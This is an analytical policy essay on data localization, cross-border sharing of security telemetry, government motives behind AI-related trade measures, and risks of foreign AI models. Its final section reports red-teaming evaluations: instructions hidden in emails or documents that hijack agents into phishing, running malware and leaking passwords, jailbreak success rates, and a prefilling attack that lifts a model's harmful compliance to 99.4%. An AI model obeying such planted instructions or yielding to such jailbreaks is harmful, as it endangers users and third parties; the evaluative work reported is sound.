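Suppose a health ministry builds a national data centre. It buys American chips, manages them with cloud software licensed from an American company, and downloads a Chinese model to summarize patients' notes. The ministry's own staff run everything, and no supplier has remote access. Neither the chip maker nor the model's developer holds any patient data, so neither can hand it to a government. This largely solves the problem of foreign governments using their laws to spy through suppliers, but the ministry can still lose access to technology it needs.

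| What the ministry loses | What happens to the service |
|---|---|
| New chips | It continues at first and decays over years |
| Cloud software | It stops at once if the software needs its maker's permission to run; otherwise it continues and slowly decays |
| Model updates | It continues, but falls behind newer services |
| Security patches | It continues at first and becomes unsafe, perhaps within weeks |

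American export rules can stop the ministry from buying more chips, but the chips it already has will keep working. Some will fail each year and more hospitals will want to use the service, but the ministry would have years to adjust. It could prepare by keeping spare parts, limiting demand or buying chips from more than one country.

The cloud software is the most likely cause of a sudden stop. Some programs regularly contact their maker to check the customer's licence, and others depend on a control system that the maker runs. The maker could quickly disable either kind. Software that runs entirely on the ministry's machines would keep working after the maker ended support, and the ministry could keep using and repairing open-source software. When choosing a supplier, the ministry should therefore check whether the supplier's software still runs without an outside connection.

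If Beijing stopped Chinese developers from releasing new versions of the model, the quality of the summaries would not immediately change. After a year or two, doctors might notice that other hospitals had better tools, and the ministry could switch to another open-weight model if one was available.

Losing security patches is dangerous even though systems would keep working at first, because attackers keep looking for flaws, increasingly with AI. Patches for open-source software would remain public, but patches for the chips' drivers and built-in software come mainly from the chips' American maker. If the maker withheld them, the ministry might have to disconnect the data centre from outside networks or shut parts of it down to protect patients' records.

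The same drivers, the American software that makes the chips work, could keep the data centre out of level 4. That level is the strictest for European sovereignty and requires effective control over all software components. The Chinese model would not count against the data centre, because the Act leaves models out.

Owning the data centre gives the ministry time to replace what it loses, provided the cloud software can run without its maker. Security patches are the most urgent to replace. To protect the system without them, the ministry's engineers would need early warning of new attacks, and much of that information would come from defenders in other countries.

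## The case for letting security data cross borders

A health ministry with its own data centre still needs to know what attackers are doing elsewhere. Intruders often try the same method on many victims, so the first hospital they break into can warn the others. The warning depends on threat telemetry, the computer and network records that defenders use to spot attacks, such as addresses, logins and file fingerprints. Some of these records identify people, so a rule that keeps personal data inside a country can also stop the warning from reaching hospitals abroad.

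Peter Swire, who teaches law and cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, has argued since at least 2022 for letting security data cross borders, and Mythos Preview gave him a new reason. In *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows* (May 2026), he argued that AI can now find thousands of serious flaws, write working code to exploit them and link several exploits into one attack. Defenders who once had weeks to respond may now have hours, so they need to hear from an attack's first victims wherever those victims are.

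He asks governments not to add new limits on security data, to weigh the benefits of a transfer as well as its risks, and to write cybersecurity exceptions into laws that obstruct transfers. He would share data among "aligned defenders" and presumably not with adversary countries. This approach is largely compatible with the American rule, which names six countries, but not with rules that treat all foreign destinations alike.

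Banks need much of the same data to catch fraud. Swire cites a 2025 survey of anti-fraud leaders at top financial institutions, most of whom reported that 50 to 70% of their confirmed fraud cases contained cyber data. Most also said they heard about data breaches only after fraud losses had begun.

### The central bankers' version

Swire quotes a 2026 report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The report found that differing privacy laws and regulations had "exacerbated" the fragmentation of data and that defenders often "cannot easily share data across borders". The laws therefore make fragmentation worse but are not its only cause. The consultancy iason (2026), summarizing the BIS paper *In data we trust?* by Crisanto, Currat and colleagues (2026), lists fragmentation in finance alongside inconsistent data quality and reliance on old computer systems.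 A bank whose own departments cannot combine their records will gain little from permission to send them abroad.

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a BIS bulletin published in July, makes the economic argument for sharing. A bank that finds a flaw in widely used software bears the cost of finding it, while every other user of the software shares the benefit. Banks therefore look for and disclose fewer flaws than would be best for them collectively. Aldasoro and colleagues call cross-border information-sharing "indispensable", but they accept that geopolitics may limit it, particularly for threat intelligence, the kind of data Swire most wants to move.

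They also estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. These prices are per attempt, and a cheap model may well fail. But when an attacker can afford to try the same thing in many countries, defenders in those countries have more to learn from one another.

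### How fast attackers exploit new flaws

Swire supports his case with three figures for the average time between the discovery of a flaw and its confirmed use by a real attacker: 2.3 years in 2018, 23.2 days in 2025 and about 20 hours by the spring of 2026. He takes them from a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. They appear to originate in the Zero Day Clock, a project launched in March 2026 by Sergej Epp, security chief of the company Sysdig, and collaborators. StackHawk, a security company, also reports the Clock's 2018 average as 2.3 years.

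Zero Day Clock measures the time from a flaw's publication in the US National Vulnerability Database, rather than from its discovery, to the first known exploit. Someone may have discovered the flaw months earlier and kept quiet while the software's maker prepared a patch.

Zero Day Clock's preferred average leaves out the shortest 5% and the longest 5% of the times. *The Collapse* also gives its medians, which fell even faster, from 771 days for flaws published in 2018 to 84 days for 2021, about 6 days for 2023, 4 hours for 2024 and zero for 2025.

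The real fall was probably less steep. In 2018 almost nobody kept systematic lists of exploited flaws, as jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) points out, so some early attacks may have been recorded late or not at all. The 2026 average also includes only flaws that attackers exploited quickly, while the 2018 average can include flaws first exploited up to eight years after publication. A flaw published in March 2026 and first exploited in 2028, for example, cannot be in the data yet.

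The 20-hour figure is also out of date. IT Brief UK reported that the average was minus 8 hours by 23 July 2026, and StackHawk has since given it as minus 23 hours. A negative time means attackers were using the flaw before the database published it. This strengthens Swire's argument, because before publication most defenders have no patch to install and no official description of the flaw, so their only warning may be a record of attacks on someone else.

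All these averages cover only flaws that attackers have exploited. Grimes (2026) writes in *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock* that less than 2% of flaws are ever exploited.

Even if attackers exploit only a small, steady share of flaws, they will exploit more as the total grows. For example, if they exploit 1.4% of the flaws recorded each year and the number recorded doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, they would exploit 1,400 a year instead of 700. A hospital's engineers could manage that many, about four a day, if they knew which four, and reports of real attacks elsewhere are one of the best ways to find out.

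### Which defences need foreign data

Swire's article is based on two academic studies. One is *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024), which identifies three defensive techniques that would work less well if personal data could not leave a country.

Threat hunting is the search for intruders who have already got past a company's defences. Hunters compare their own logs with a large pool of other victims' records, including usernames, file names and internet addresses.

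Defenders must also stop privilege escalation, in which an intruder uses one stolen account to reach more powerful ones. Suppose an employee in the EU opens a malicious attachment and an intruder moves from her account into her company's American systems. To trace the intruder, the security team needs to see which accounts he used, and when, on machines in both places. If EU law kept her login records in Europe, a team in the United States would see only what the intruder did on the American systems.

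The remaining technique is red teaming, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and report what they find. Testers who reach the company's systems in another country may find personal data that they cannot lawfully transfer out of that country. Criminals ignore such restrictions, so they may learn more about the company's weaknesses than the company does.

Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues (2023) explain how they reached these judgements in a draft with the same title. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts 196 attack techniques under 14 tactics, or goals, such as stealing passwords or staying hidden. For each tactic, they asked what personal data a defender would need. They concluded that losing this data would hinder information sharing for defence against every tactic except "execution", the running of malicious code. They then checked their three techniques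 against guidance from the EU's own cybersecurity agency, which expects companies to use all of them.

They call part of this work an "academic exercise", which is accurate because they worked out what defenders would lose without observing any who had lost it.

Three of the six authors worked for CrowdStrike, a security company that pools telemetry from its customers' computers, and Microsoft supported the research. Swire is also senior counsel at the law firm Alston & Bird and research director of the Cross-Border Data Forum, a group that works on international data transfers. These interests don't make the reasoning wrong, and CrowdStrike's engineers know better than most people what threat hunters look at. But much of the research on this question has similar backing. *Does Data Localization Adequately Balance Privacy and Security?* (2023), which also warns that localization affects the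 sharing of threat information, is a Columbia University student report for Palo Alto Networks, another security company.

### Halving the sensors

The 2024 article also contains a mathematical model. An attacker scans 100 million internet addresses for a flaw that nobody else knows about, trying one a minute to avoid attention. A security company protects 100,000 of the machines and recognizes the attack as soon as he contacts any of them, so each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of being detected. In the draft's calculation, the company needs 27 hours to have an 80% chance of detecting him. If localization splits its network into two halves that cannot communicate, each half needs 55 hours. The formula gives nearer 54, so halving the number of protected machines almost exactly doubles the detection time.

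The arithmetic is correct, but the result assumes that the two halves exchange nothing. Together they still have 100,000 protected machines, so there is still an 80% chance that at least one half will detect the attacker within 27 hours. The other half waits longer only if it isn't warned. In this model, the raw records could stay in the country where they were collected as long as a short warning crossed the border.

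Swire and colleagues' better argument for moving the records themselves is that modern detection software learns what normal activity looks like from large and varied data. A program trained on one small country's records will probably miss more attacks and raise more false alarms. The model does not include this effect, and Swire and colleagues give no figure for it.

### Thirteen of fourteen controls

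Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, look at how companies organize their security. They went through the 14 groups of security controls in the 2013 edition of ISO 27002, a widely used international standard, and asked whether each would be harder to follow if personal data could not leave a country. They answered yes for 13. The exception was physical security, such as locks and guards, which is local anyway. (The 13 of 14 attackers' tactics in the other article is a separate count that happens to give the same numbers.)

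Some of the 13 problems are serious. Investigators who specialize in break-ins may live on another continent and need the victim's logs within hours. Many companies provide round-the-clock coverage by passing urgent work between offices across time zones, which they cannot do if only local staff may open the records. A ban on foreign backups would be dangerous for a country at war, and Swire and Kennedy-Mayo give Ukraine as an example.

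Other problems are closer to nuisances. For example, a foreign manager might be unable to check which local employees had finished their security training. The count of 13 gives this the same weight as a blocked investigation, so it shows how widely localization would interfere with security work but is a poor measure of how much damage it would do.

The effect also depends on how many countries have strict rules. If only the EU had them, a company could move its security team to Europe and bring all its data there. If India had them as well, no single team could see all the data. Large markets could support good local security services, but the best foreign companies might decide that small countries were no longer worth serving.

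Swire and Kennedy-Mayo analyse only "hard" localization, which prohibits transfers altogether, and do not try to establish which existing laws do this. They identify the direction of each effect but do not measure its size, and they accept that a rule might help security in one way while harming it in another.

Neither study measures breaches. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo found no earlier systematic study of the subject when they reviewed the literature, and in 2020 the OECD had called it "ripe for further research". The BIS bulletin does not compare breach rates in countries with and without localization either. Such a comparison would be difficult. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that breach data is incomplete, partly because attackers do not report their attacks, and a country that detects more breaches can look less safe than one that misses them.

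### Five sightings

Pooling security data across borders could help defenders recognize attacks much sooner. Suppose they need to see a new attack campaign five times to recognize it, because one odd login means little but five similar ones form a pattern. If the campaign is seen twice an hour worldwide, defenders who pool their data would recognize it in about two and a half hours. A country with 5% of the sightings would see it only once every ten hours, so it would need about 50 hours on its own.

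| Who sees what | Sightings an hour | Time to reach five |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pools their records | 2 | 2.5 hours |
| The country sees only its own | 0.1 | 50 hours |
| The country keeps its own but receives everyone else's | 2 | 2.5 hours |
| Everyone else, without the country's records | 1.9 | About 2.6 hours |

The difference between 2.5 and 50 hours could decide whether a hospital loses its records. According to CrowdStrike's 2022 figures, intruders took about an hour and a half on average to move from the first computer to others, so even defenders who pool their data would be too late for the earliest victims, though they could still protect most of the later ones.

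The example assumes that sightings arrive at a steady rate, that each is equally informative and that the attackers strike everywhere at once. If they attacked only this country, foreign records would not help. A region with 25% of the sightings would need 10 hours on its own, which supports the point that small countries lose most.

The 50-hour figure depends above all on the assumptions that local rules block the data in both directions and that nobody sends a warning. A typical localization law stops records from leaving a country but not from entering it. A country with such a law could therefore benefit from everyone else's openness while delaying the others by only a few minutes, as the last two rows show. Swire and colleagues suggest that the others might then refuse to share with it. If every country kept its records at home, they would all be in the position shown in the second row.

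### Do the rules really block this data?

Many localization laws do not prohibit most transfers of security data. This is a better defense of localization than the one its defenders often give, that the laws make exceptions for security. As of 2023, Swire and colleagues knew of no law that banned transfers in general but allowed them for detecting criminal attacks.

The American rule does not restrict telemetry sent to France or Japan, unless the recipient is a covered person, such as a company half owned by a Chinese firm. India's 2023 act will allow most transfers to countries the government has not restricted. China's exemption for small exports of ordinary personal data would cover many individual companies, but probably not a security firm with thousands of customers.

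The EU is the hardest case and the one Swire and his co-authors discuss most. European law treats an internet address as personal data when someone can link it to a person. After a 2020 court ruling limited transfers to the United States, Portugal's data protection authority ordered a government agency to stop using the American security company Cloudflare. Austrian and French regulators found that using Google Analytics was unlawful because it might send internet addresses to the United States.

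Since July 2023, American companies have been able to join a certification programme that lets them receive Europeans' data. The EU's NIS2 directive also allows national incident response teams to exchange information, including personal data, with teams outside the EU if they comply with data protection law. But EU law has no general exception for transferring security data. If a court struck down the arrangement with the United States, as happened to its predecessor in 2020, companies that rely on it would again need another legal basis for transfers.

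Rules about cloud services could block more cross-border security work than rules about personal data do. Italy drafted, then abandoned, a decree that would have required security services for its most sensitive organizations to keep all their equipment and staff in Italy. The European Commission's draft cloud law would require providers at level 2 and above to keep all operating staff in the EU, so they probably could not hand a night-time alarm to their engineers in California.

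Legal uncertainty can stop a transfer that the law would allow. The *LRS AG Joint virtual meeting Agenda* (2026) of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes the legal obstacle to sharing fraud data as a lack of explicit permission or guidance. A bank's lawyers may well advise against a transfer if nobody will confirm that it is legal. Regulators can fix this without changing the law. In September 2025, the US Treasury's financial crime office told banks that they could share the facts behind a confidential suspicious activity report as long as they did not reveal whether the report existed, according to American Banker's *IMF urges banks to share data to fight fraud*.

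### Sending the pattern and keeping the records

Some of the most useful warnings contain no personal data. A file fingerprint, for example, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. By comparing fingerprints, a hospital in Lyon can check whether it has the same malicious program as a bank in Seoul without either sending its logs. Descriptions of a security flaw or an attack method can cross borders just as easily.

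This works less well when there is no malicious file. Many intruders now buy stolen passwords and log in like ordinary employees. Defenders then have to look for odd behaviour, such as an account being used on several machines at once or at three in the morning, and the records that reveal it are about a particular person. Swire and colleagues considered replacing names and addresses with coded versions that defenders could still compare, but found that few organizations had done this and doubted it was always feasible.

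Banks have started to test similar methods against fraud. According to AMLP Forum, Swift, which runs the main messaging network for international payments, and 13 banks tried privacy-protecting software on more than 10 million test transactions. In one case, the software let them check suspicious accounts with one another in real time. The BIS has its own effort, *Project Nadim*, to study how countries could exchange fraud patterns found in local data. These trials are encouraging, but intrusion records are more varied than payments, and an investigator following a live intruder may not know in advance which pattern to look for.

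### Who else could read the records

Keeping telemetry in its home country can protect it from foreign governments. A security company often needs nearly as much access to a customer's network as the customer's own administrators have. If an American company monitors a European ministry, a US court or intelligence agency may be able to demand the data it has collected.

Swire and colleagues doubt that most security data would interest another government. They may be right, but a spy would value a list of who logs in to a defence ministry, when and from where. Biden's order on bulk data is based on the danger that an adversary could combine such ordinary-looking records.

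Local storage alone would not keep data from American authorities, since the CLOUD Act applies wherever an American company stores it. Local storage also makes the data easier for the country's own authorities to access. Funk and Brody (2024), in *The Human Rights Costs of Data Localization Around the World*, warn that this can make abuse easier where the rule of law is weak.

A pooled store of security data is also an attractive target, because whoever breaks into it could learn how thousands of organizations defend themselves, and perhaps which attacks they have failed to notice. BIS's *When machines attack* (2026) warns that when many financial firms rely on the same cloud, software and AI providers, one provider's failure or policy decision can affect all of them. In June, for example, a single order cut off Anthropic's partners' access to Mythos.

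Splitting the store into national copies would limit the damage from any one break-in, but each copy would need its own security staff, and small countries would struggle to hire skilled people. For the most sensitive networks, such as those of defence ministries, it probably makes sense to keep detailed logs at home and send only fingerprints and warnings abroad. An ordinary hospital's engineers could not find a skilled intruder by themselves, so letting a foreign company read the hospital's logs is probably the smaller risk.

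## Is fear of AI the cause, or an older motive?

A government worried only about AI-enabled intrusion would probably let most security logs leave the country, because its own defenders see too few attacks to recognize new ones quickly. Some localization rules restrict those logs anyway, so governments may be using AI as a new justification for policies they already wanted.

Fear of AI could play three roles in a government measure. It is the first cause if the government wouldn't have acted without it. It is an accelerator if the government would have acted anyway, but later or less forcefully. It is only a justification if the government would have taken the same measure at the same time anyway and officials mention AI when they defend it.

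### The older motives

Fear of foreign surveillance shaped data laws long before chatbots existed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how American agencies collected foreigners' data from technology companies. Russia passed a law the next year requiring companies to store Russians' personal data in Russia. The EU's highest court struck down two successive arrangements for sending data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. The worry was much the same in June 2025, when the French Senate asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said no, according to an account quoted by the House of Lords Library.

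Distrust of a particular government is a narrower motive. It produces rules that name countries or set conditions that one country's laws don't meet, and it should fade if that government changes. Industrial protection gives domestic companies customers they would otherwise lose, so it tends to exclude suppliers from friendly and hostile countries alike. Governments also restrict foreign companies to win concessions in trade negotiations, and they impose and lift these restrictions as the talks proceed.

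Censorship is harder to separate from security as a motive. A foreign chatbot may answer questions that domestic ones must refuse, and local storage lets the local police obtain users' records. A rule meant to censor will usually regulate what a service tells people as well as where it keeps their data.

### Four tests and their weaknesses

These motives can coexist, and officials rarely admit to the less respectable ones. But four questions help to separate them.

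If the government had prepared the measure before the AI event that supposedly prompted it, that event can't be the original cause, though an earlier one might be.

The reason given in a law's text is the weakest test of motive, because lawmakers have an incentive to cite security. World Trade Organization rules let a government break its trade commitments to protect essential security interests, and American emergency law lets a president block foreign transactions only after declaring an unusual threat from abroad.

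A rule much broader than the stated threat requires probably has another purpose, although officials may also have drafted it badly because they were in a hurry.

If a government drops or weakens the measure when it conflicts with trade, it wanted something else more, though its fear may still have been sincere.

### Two data laws

China's legislature adopted the Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, six years before ChatGPT. The law's first article lists its purposes, including network security, "cyberspace sovereignty" and national security, and does not mention AI. The law's data storage requirement applies regardless of which foreign country the data would go to, as one would expect from a state that wants authority over data in general. Beijing partly loosened its data export rules in 2024, when it was trying to win back foreign investors. The law did not address AI until the amendments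 of January 2026, so fear of AI is at most a late justification for it.

The American rule on bulk data is a better candidate for a measure caused by fear of AI. Biden cited AI as a reason in his order, but the national emergency he expanded dates from 2019 and originally concerned foreign technology in American communications networks. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen personnel and background-check records on about 22 million people, so it already had a reason to worry about what China could do with such data.

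The rule's scope fits the threat fairly well, though it leaves out theft. The rule took effect in April 2025, as Washington and Beijing were raising tariffs on each other, and remained in force when they made a truce later that year. But the known lawsuits come from private plaintiffs, so the rule has not yet been put to the harder test of a government penalty against a large Chinese company during negotiations. Some such rule was probably coming anyway, but AI added to the reasons for it and seems to have hastened it.

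### Europe's cloud proposal

The European Commission published its cloud proposal nine days before the US order against Anthropic, so the order cannot have caused it. *Deconstructing and achieving digital sovereignty for Europe* (2026), a February briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, had already discussed the Commission's new Cloud Sovereignty Framework.

*Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, a June newsletter from the German Marshall Fund, says the proposal is aimed "not eastward, but westward". Brussels was alarmed that the White House might cut off critical services, and the order reinforced that view of Washington as unreliable. This is a fear of losing technology, including AI, rather than of what AI can do. The proposal's scope supports that reading, since it covers ordinary cloud services and does not include the origin of AI models in its assurance levels.

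Industrial policy is also a motive, since the Commission wants European providers to recover market share. But protectionism alone would not explain why American companies can still qualify for the two lower levels. GMF points out that Trump will have left office before many of the provisions are due to take effect. Distrust of him therefore can't be the whole explanation either, unless Brussels expects his successors to behave the same way.

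The proposal is not yet law, so the trade test is still to come. For now, the June order serves as a justification. It will count as an accelerator if it leads the Parliament and the Council to pass a stronger law or to pass one sooner.

### China's Claude Code warning

China's industry ministry published its warning eight days after a Reddit user exposed the hidden code in Claude Code. Nothing suggests that officials had prepared the warning earlier. It applied only to the affected versions and let users update. A ministry trying to protect Chinese coding tools would more likely have told everyone to stop using the product.

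This is the only one of the five measures that a specific event involving an AI product clearly triggered. But officials objected that a program sent information about its users to a foreign company, a complaint they could also have made about a web browser. The first cause was fear of surveillance, increased by distrust of an American supplier. The trade test shows little here, because Anthropic did not officially serve Chinese customers and Beijing gave up almost nothing by warning them.

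### The blacklist Washington did not extend

American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to any company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department is likely to refuse. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list. The department never published the additions, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters report from June. People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

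The sources are unnamed, and the bureau did not directly answer questions about the delay. But the list is public, and the department had added nobody to it since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. The department does not seem to have added DeepSeek since June.

A senior State Department official said in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted American chips. A listing would have addressed the chip problem by limiting what DeepSeek could buy. It would not have stopped Americans from using DeepSeek's models, so it would not have addressed fears about what those models might do.

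Many of the other companies had little to do with chatbots. Several had allegedly supplied Russian drones that Poland recovered in September 2025, and others made drones and robot dogs for China's military. Malay Mail quotes Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, who said the gap showed trade policy "overshadowing" a critical security tool. The delay therefore shows that trade outranked a range of security concerns, old and new, but it isn't evidence that officials were insincere about AI in particular.

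Trade did not stop every measure against Chinese technology, either. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies, which bars them from Pentagon business but lets them keep operating in the United States. The November rule on chips went further by tightening limits on China's indirect access to American computing power.

China also uses its own blacklist as a bargaining tool. In November it suspended measures against 11 American entities for another two months to carry out an agreement from trade talks with the US, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching" the idea of national security, as reported in the state newspaper's *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). Experts quoted in that article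 welcomed the reported delay in blacklisting DeepSeek as a way to stabilize relations.

| Measure | Prepared before the AI event? | Stated reason | Does the scope fit? | Gives way to trade? | Role of AI fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2017 localization law | Yes, years before ChatGPT | Network security and sovereignty | Far wider than any AI threat | Partly, in 2024 | Late justification |
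| US bulk data rule | The underlying emergency dates from 2019 | Espionage, blackmail and AI | Fairly well, but omits theft | Not so far | Accelerator |
| EU cloud proposal | Yes, before the June order | Foreign law and disruption of services | Fits dependence on foreign clouds, but not on models | Not yet tested | Justification; perhaps an accelerator later |
| China's Claude Code warning | No, it came eight days after the disclosure | A "security backdoor" | Closely | Hardly tested | An AI product set it off, but the fear was of surveillance |
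| US delay in listing DeepSeek and others | Approved in 2025, after DeepSeek's breakthrough | No published text; officials cite military links and chip evasion | Fits chip purchases, but not use of the models | Yes | One reason for listing DeepSeek; trade explains the delay |

None of the five began with fear of AI itself. The June order against Anthropic comes closer, because officials issued it within about a day of a warning about what Fable could do, but a quarrel with the company may also have mattered. According to GMF, Trump later told Axios that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat, which implies that he once had.

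### What businesses want

Surveys could show whether AI has changed demand for local data storage, but most come from companies that sell it or something similar. *Half of UK businesses say AI fears mean they want more control* (Hale, 2026) reported the most relevant figure on 17 September. The figure probably comes from the survey announced two days earlier in Expereo's *More Than Half of Global Businesses Want Greater Control Over Their Data* (2026). Expereo manages corporate networks and used the findings to promote "network visibility". Neither headline gives the sample size or the wording of the question, so the figure is weak evidence about motive. Far more managers will agree that AI makes them want control than would name AI if asked what worried them.

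The British cloud company Civo surveyed 1,000 UK IT leaders for its 2026 report, and 66% said they would consider switching cloud providers to regain control of their data and infrastructure, according to Civo's *Two-thirds of UK businesses want to switch cloud providers*. Civo sells "sovereign" cloud services, so it could benefit if they switched. ITPro's *Two thirds of UK enterprises want to ditch US cloud providers* reports that 58% were concerned about which country's law their AI providers fall under, and 43% said their AI work must run on computers in the UK.

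A year earlier, Civo had found similar discontent and linked it to the American tariffs of April 2025. UKTN's *Civo* (2025) describes a surge of interest in data sovereignty after the tariffs, with 45% of more than 1,000 IT leaders actively considering moving work out of the cloud. That September, a survey for the web companies team.blue and names.co.uk found that 73% of UK businesses were worried about data stored in the United States, partly because of geopolitics and volatile American policy. Yet 67% were unsure exactly where their data was, according to UKTN's *UK businesses are ‘worried’ about data being stored in the US* (2025). The surveys asked different people different questions, so they do not form a trend, but they show that British businesses were uneasy about American suppliers before Mythos or the June order.

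The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026) may be a better source, since it covers how companies use, store and transfer data, and the government does not sell cloud services. Its interviews ended in January 2026, so only the next edition can show any effect of this year's events.

### What governments mean by AI safety

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for motives in the language of official documents. They collected laws, executive orders and strategies on AI from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, and mapped which terms appear within 15 words of each other. To find the terms most closely tied to "safety", they used a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

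NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of 15-word windows that contain each term, and p(x,y) is the share that contains both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they appear only together.

In the European texts, "safety" is closest to "health" (0.517), and the best-connected procedural terms concern certification. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to approve before sale. In the American texts, the closest terms are "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), which they take as a sign that the US government treats safety as an engineering property. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is closest to "stability" (0.242), and the terms linked to enforcement concern generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang argue that the three governments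 use the same words for different things, so rivalry alone cannot explain why their rules diverge.

The American result is fragile because it may rest on a single sentence. If the window moves one word at a time, a term that occurs once appears in 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in 15 and shares 14 of them with "safety", so it seems to occur once in the texts as Guo and Zhang counted them, right beside "safety". "Reliability" also appears in 15. By the same calculation, "health" occurs at least 65 times in the European texts and "stability" at least nine times in the Chinese ones. The American documents also include Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

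The study covers rules for AI in general, not localization or model bans. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from what officials do. They go too far in rejecting the idea that the powers are competing over a single asset. Washington and Beijing may define safety differently, but they want the same chips and accuse each other of misusing the same models.

The Chinese result still helps in judging motives. If officials write about AI security and social stability as one subject, a rule against a foreign chatbot can be both a sincere security measure and censorship, and the reason given in its legal text won't show which motive mattered more.

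## Do foreign models carry dangers that bans remove?

A ban adopted for trade or political reasons can still protect people if the banned model is dangerous. Opponents of foreign models usually worry about one of four dangers. Users' data may go to the supplier's country. The model may have safeguards too weak to keep criminals from getting its help or hostile text from taking control of it. Its answers may be politically slanted, or someone may have planted a backdoor in it. The evidence for these dangers ranges from documented cases to none at all, and a ban reduces some of them much more than others.

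### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The US government renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 30 September that year, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

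Much of the comparison concerned ability and price, which matter to a buyer choosing a model but have little to do with danger. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks.

Other results were more worrying. Some of the tests involved hijacking, in which someone plants instructions to take over an AI agent, which was also the worry about OpenClaw. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

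DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though a multiple like this can make a small number sound large. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the party's talking points appeared in 5% of DeepSeek's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

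### Where the data goes

DeepSeek's handling of user data is the best documented of the four dangers because of the South Korean investigation of its app, although CAISI's main findings did not cover the issue.

To test GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending any requests to Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

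Running a model locally doesn't keep all data in the country. A hijacked agent with internet access can still send patients' records to an attacker anywhere in the world.

### Hijacking

The GLM-5.2 report suggests that poor resistance to hijacking is not a lasting feature of Chinese models. CAISI took 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one for each model and situation, hiding it in emails, calendar entries or documents. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that kept devising new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI used different attacks in 2025, so the two reports don't show exactly how much Chinese models have improved. But a ban on Chinese models based on the 2025 results would have excluded GLM-5.2 because of a weakness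 in DeepSeek's models.

American models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each. The success rate of attacks varied sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always safer. In earlier work, CAISI found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor but did far worse against new ones testers designed for it. A model may therefore score well only because nobody has yet attacked it seriously.

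A lower success rate also protects users less when the attacker can keep trying. Suppose one agent obeys 1% of hostile emails and another obeys 12%, each independently of the others. An attacker who sends 50 emails will almost certainly hijack the weaker agent and has about a 40% chance of hijacking the stronger one. A hospital that replaced the weaker model with the stronger one would be safer, but it would still need to limit what its agent could do.

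### Help for criminals

A model that helps criminals mostly harms people who never chose to use it. CAISI sent 30 clearly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But the model never refused any of 10 longer tasks that involved writing code to exploit real software flaws, with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

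Better refusals may not withstand attacks for long. In November 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that compliance rose to as much as 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves.

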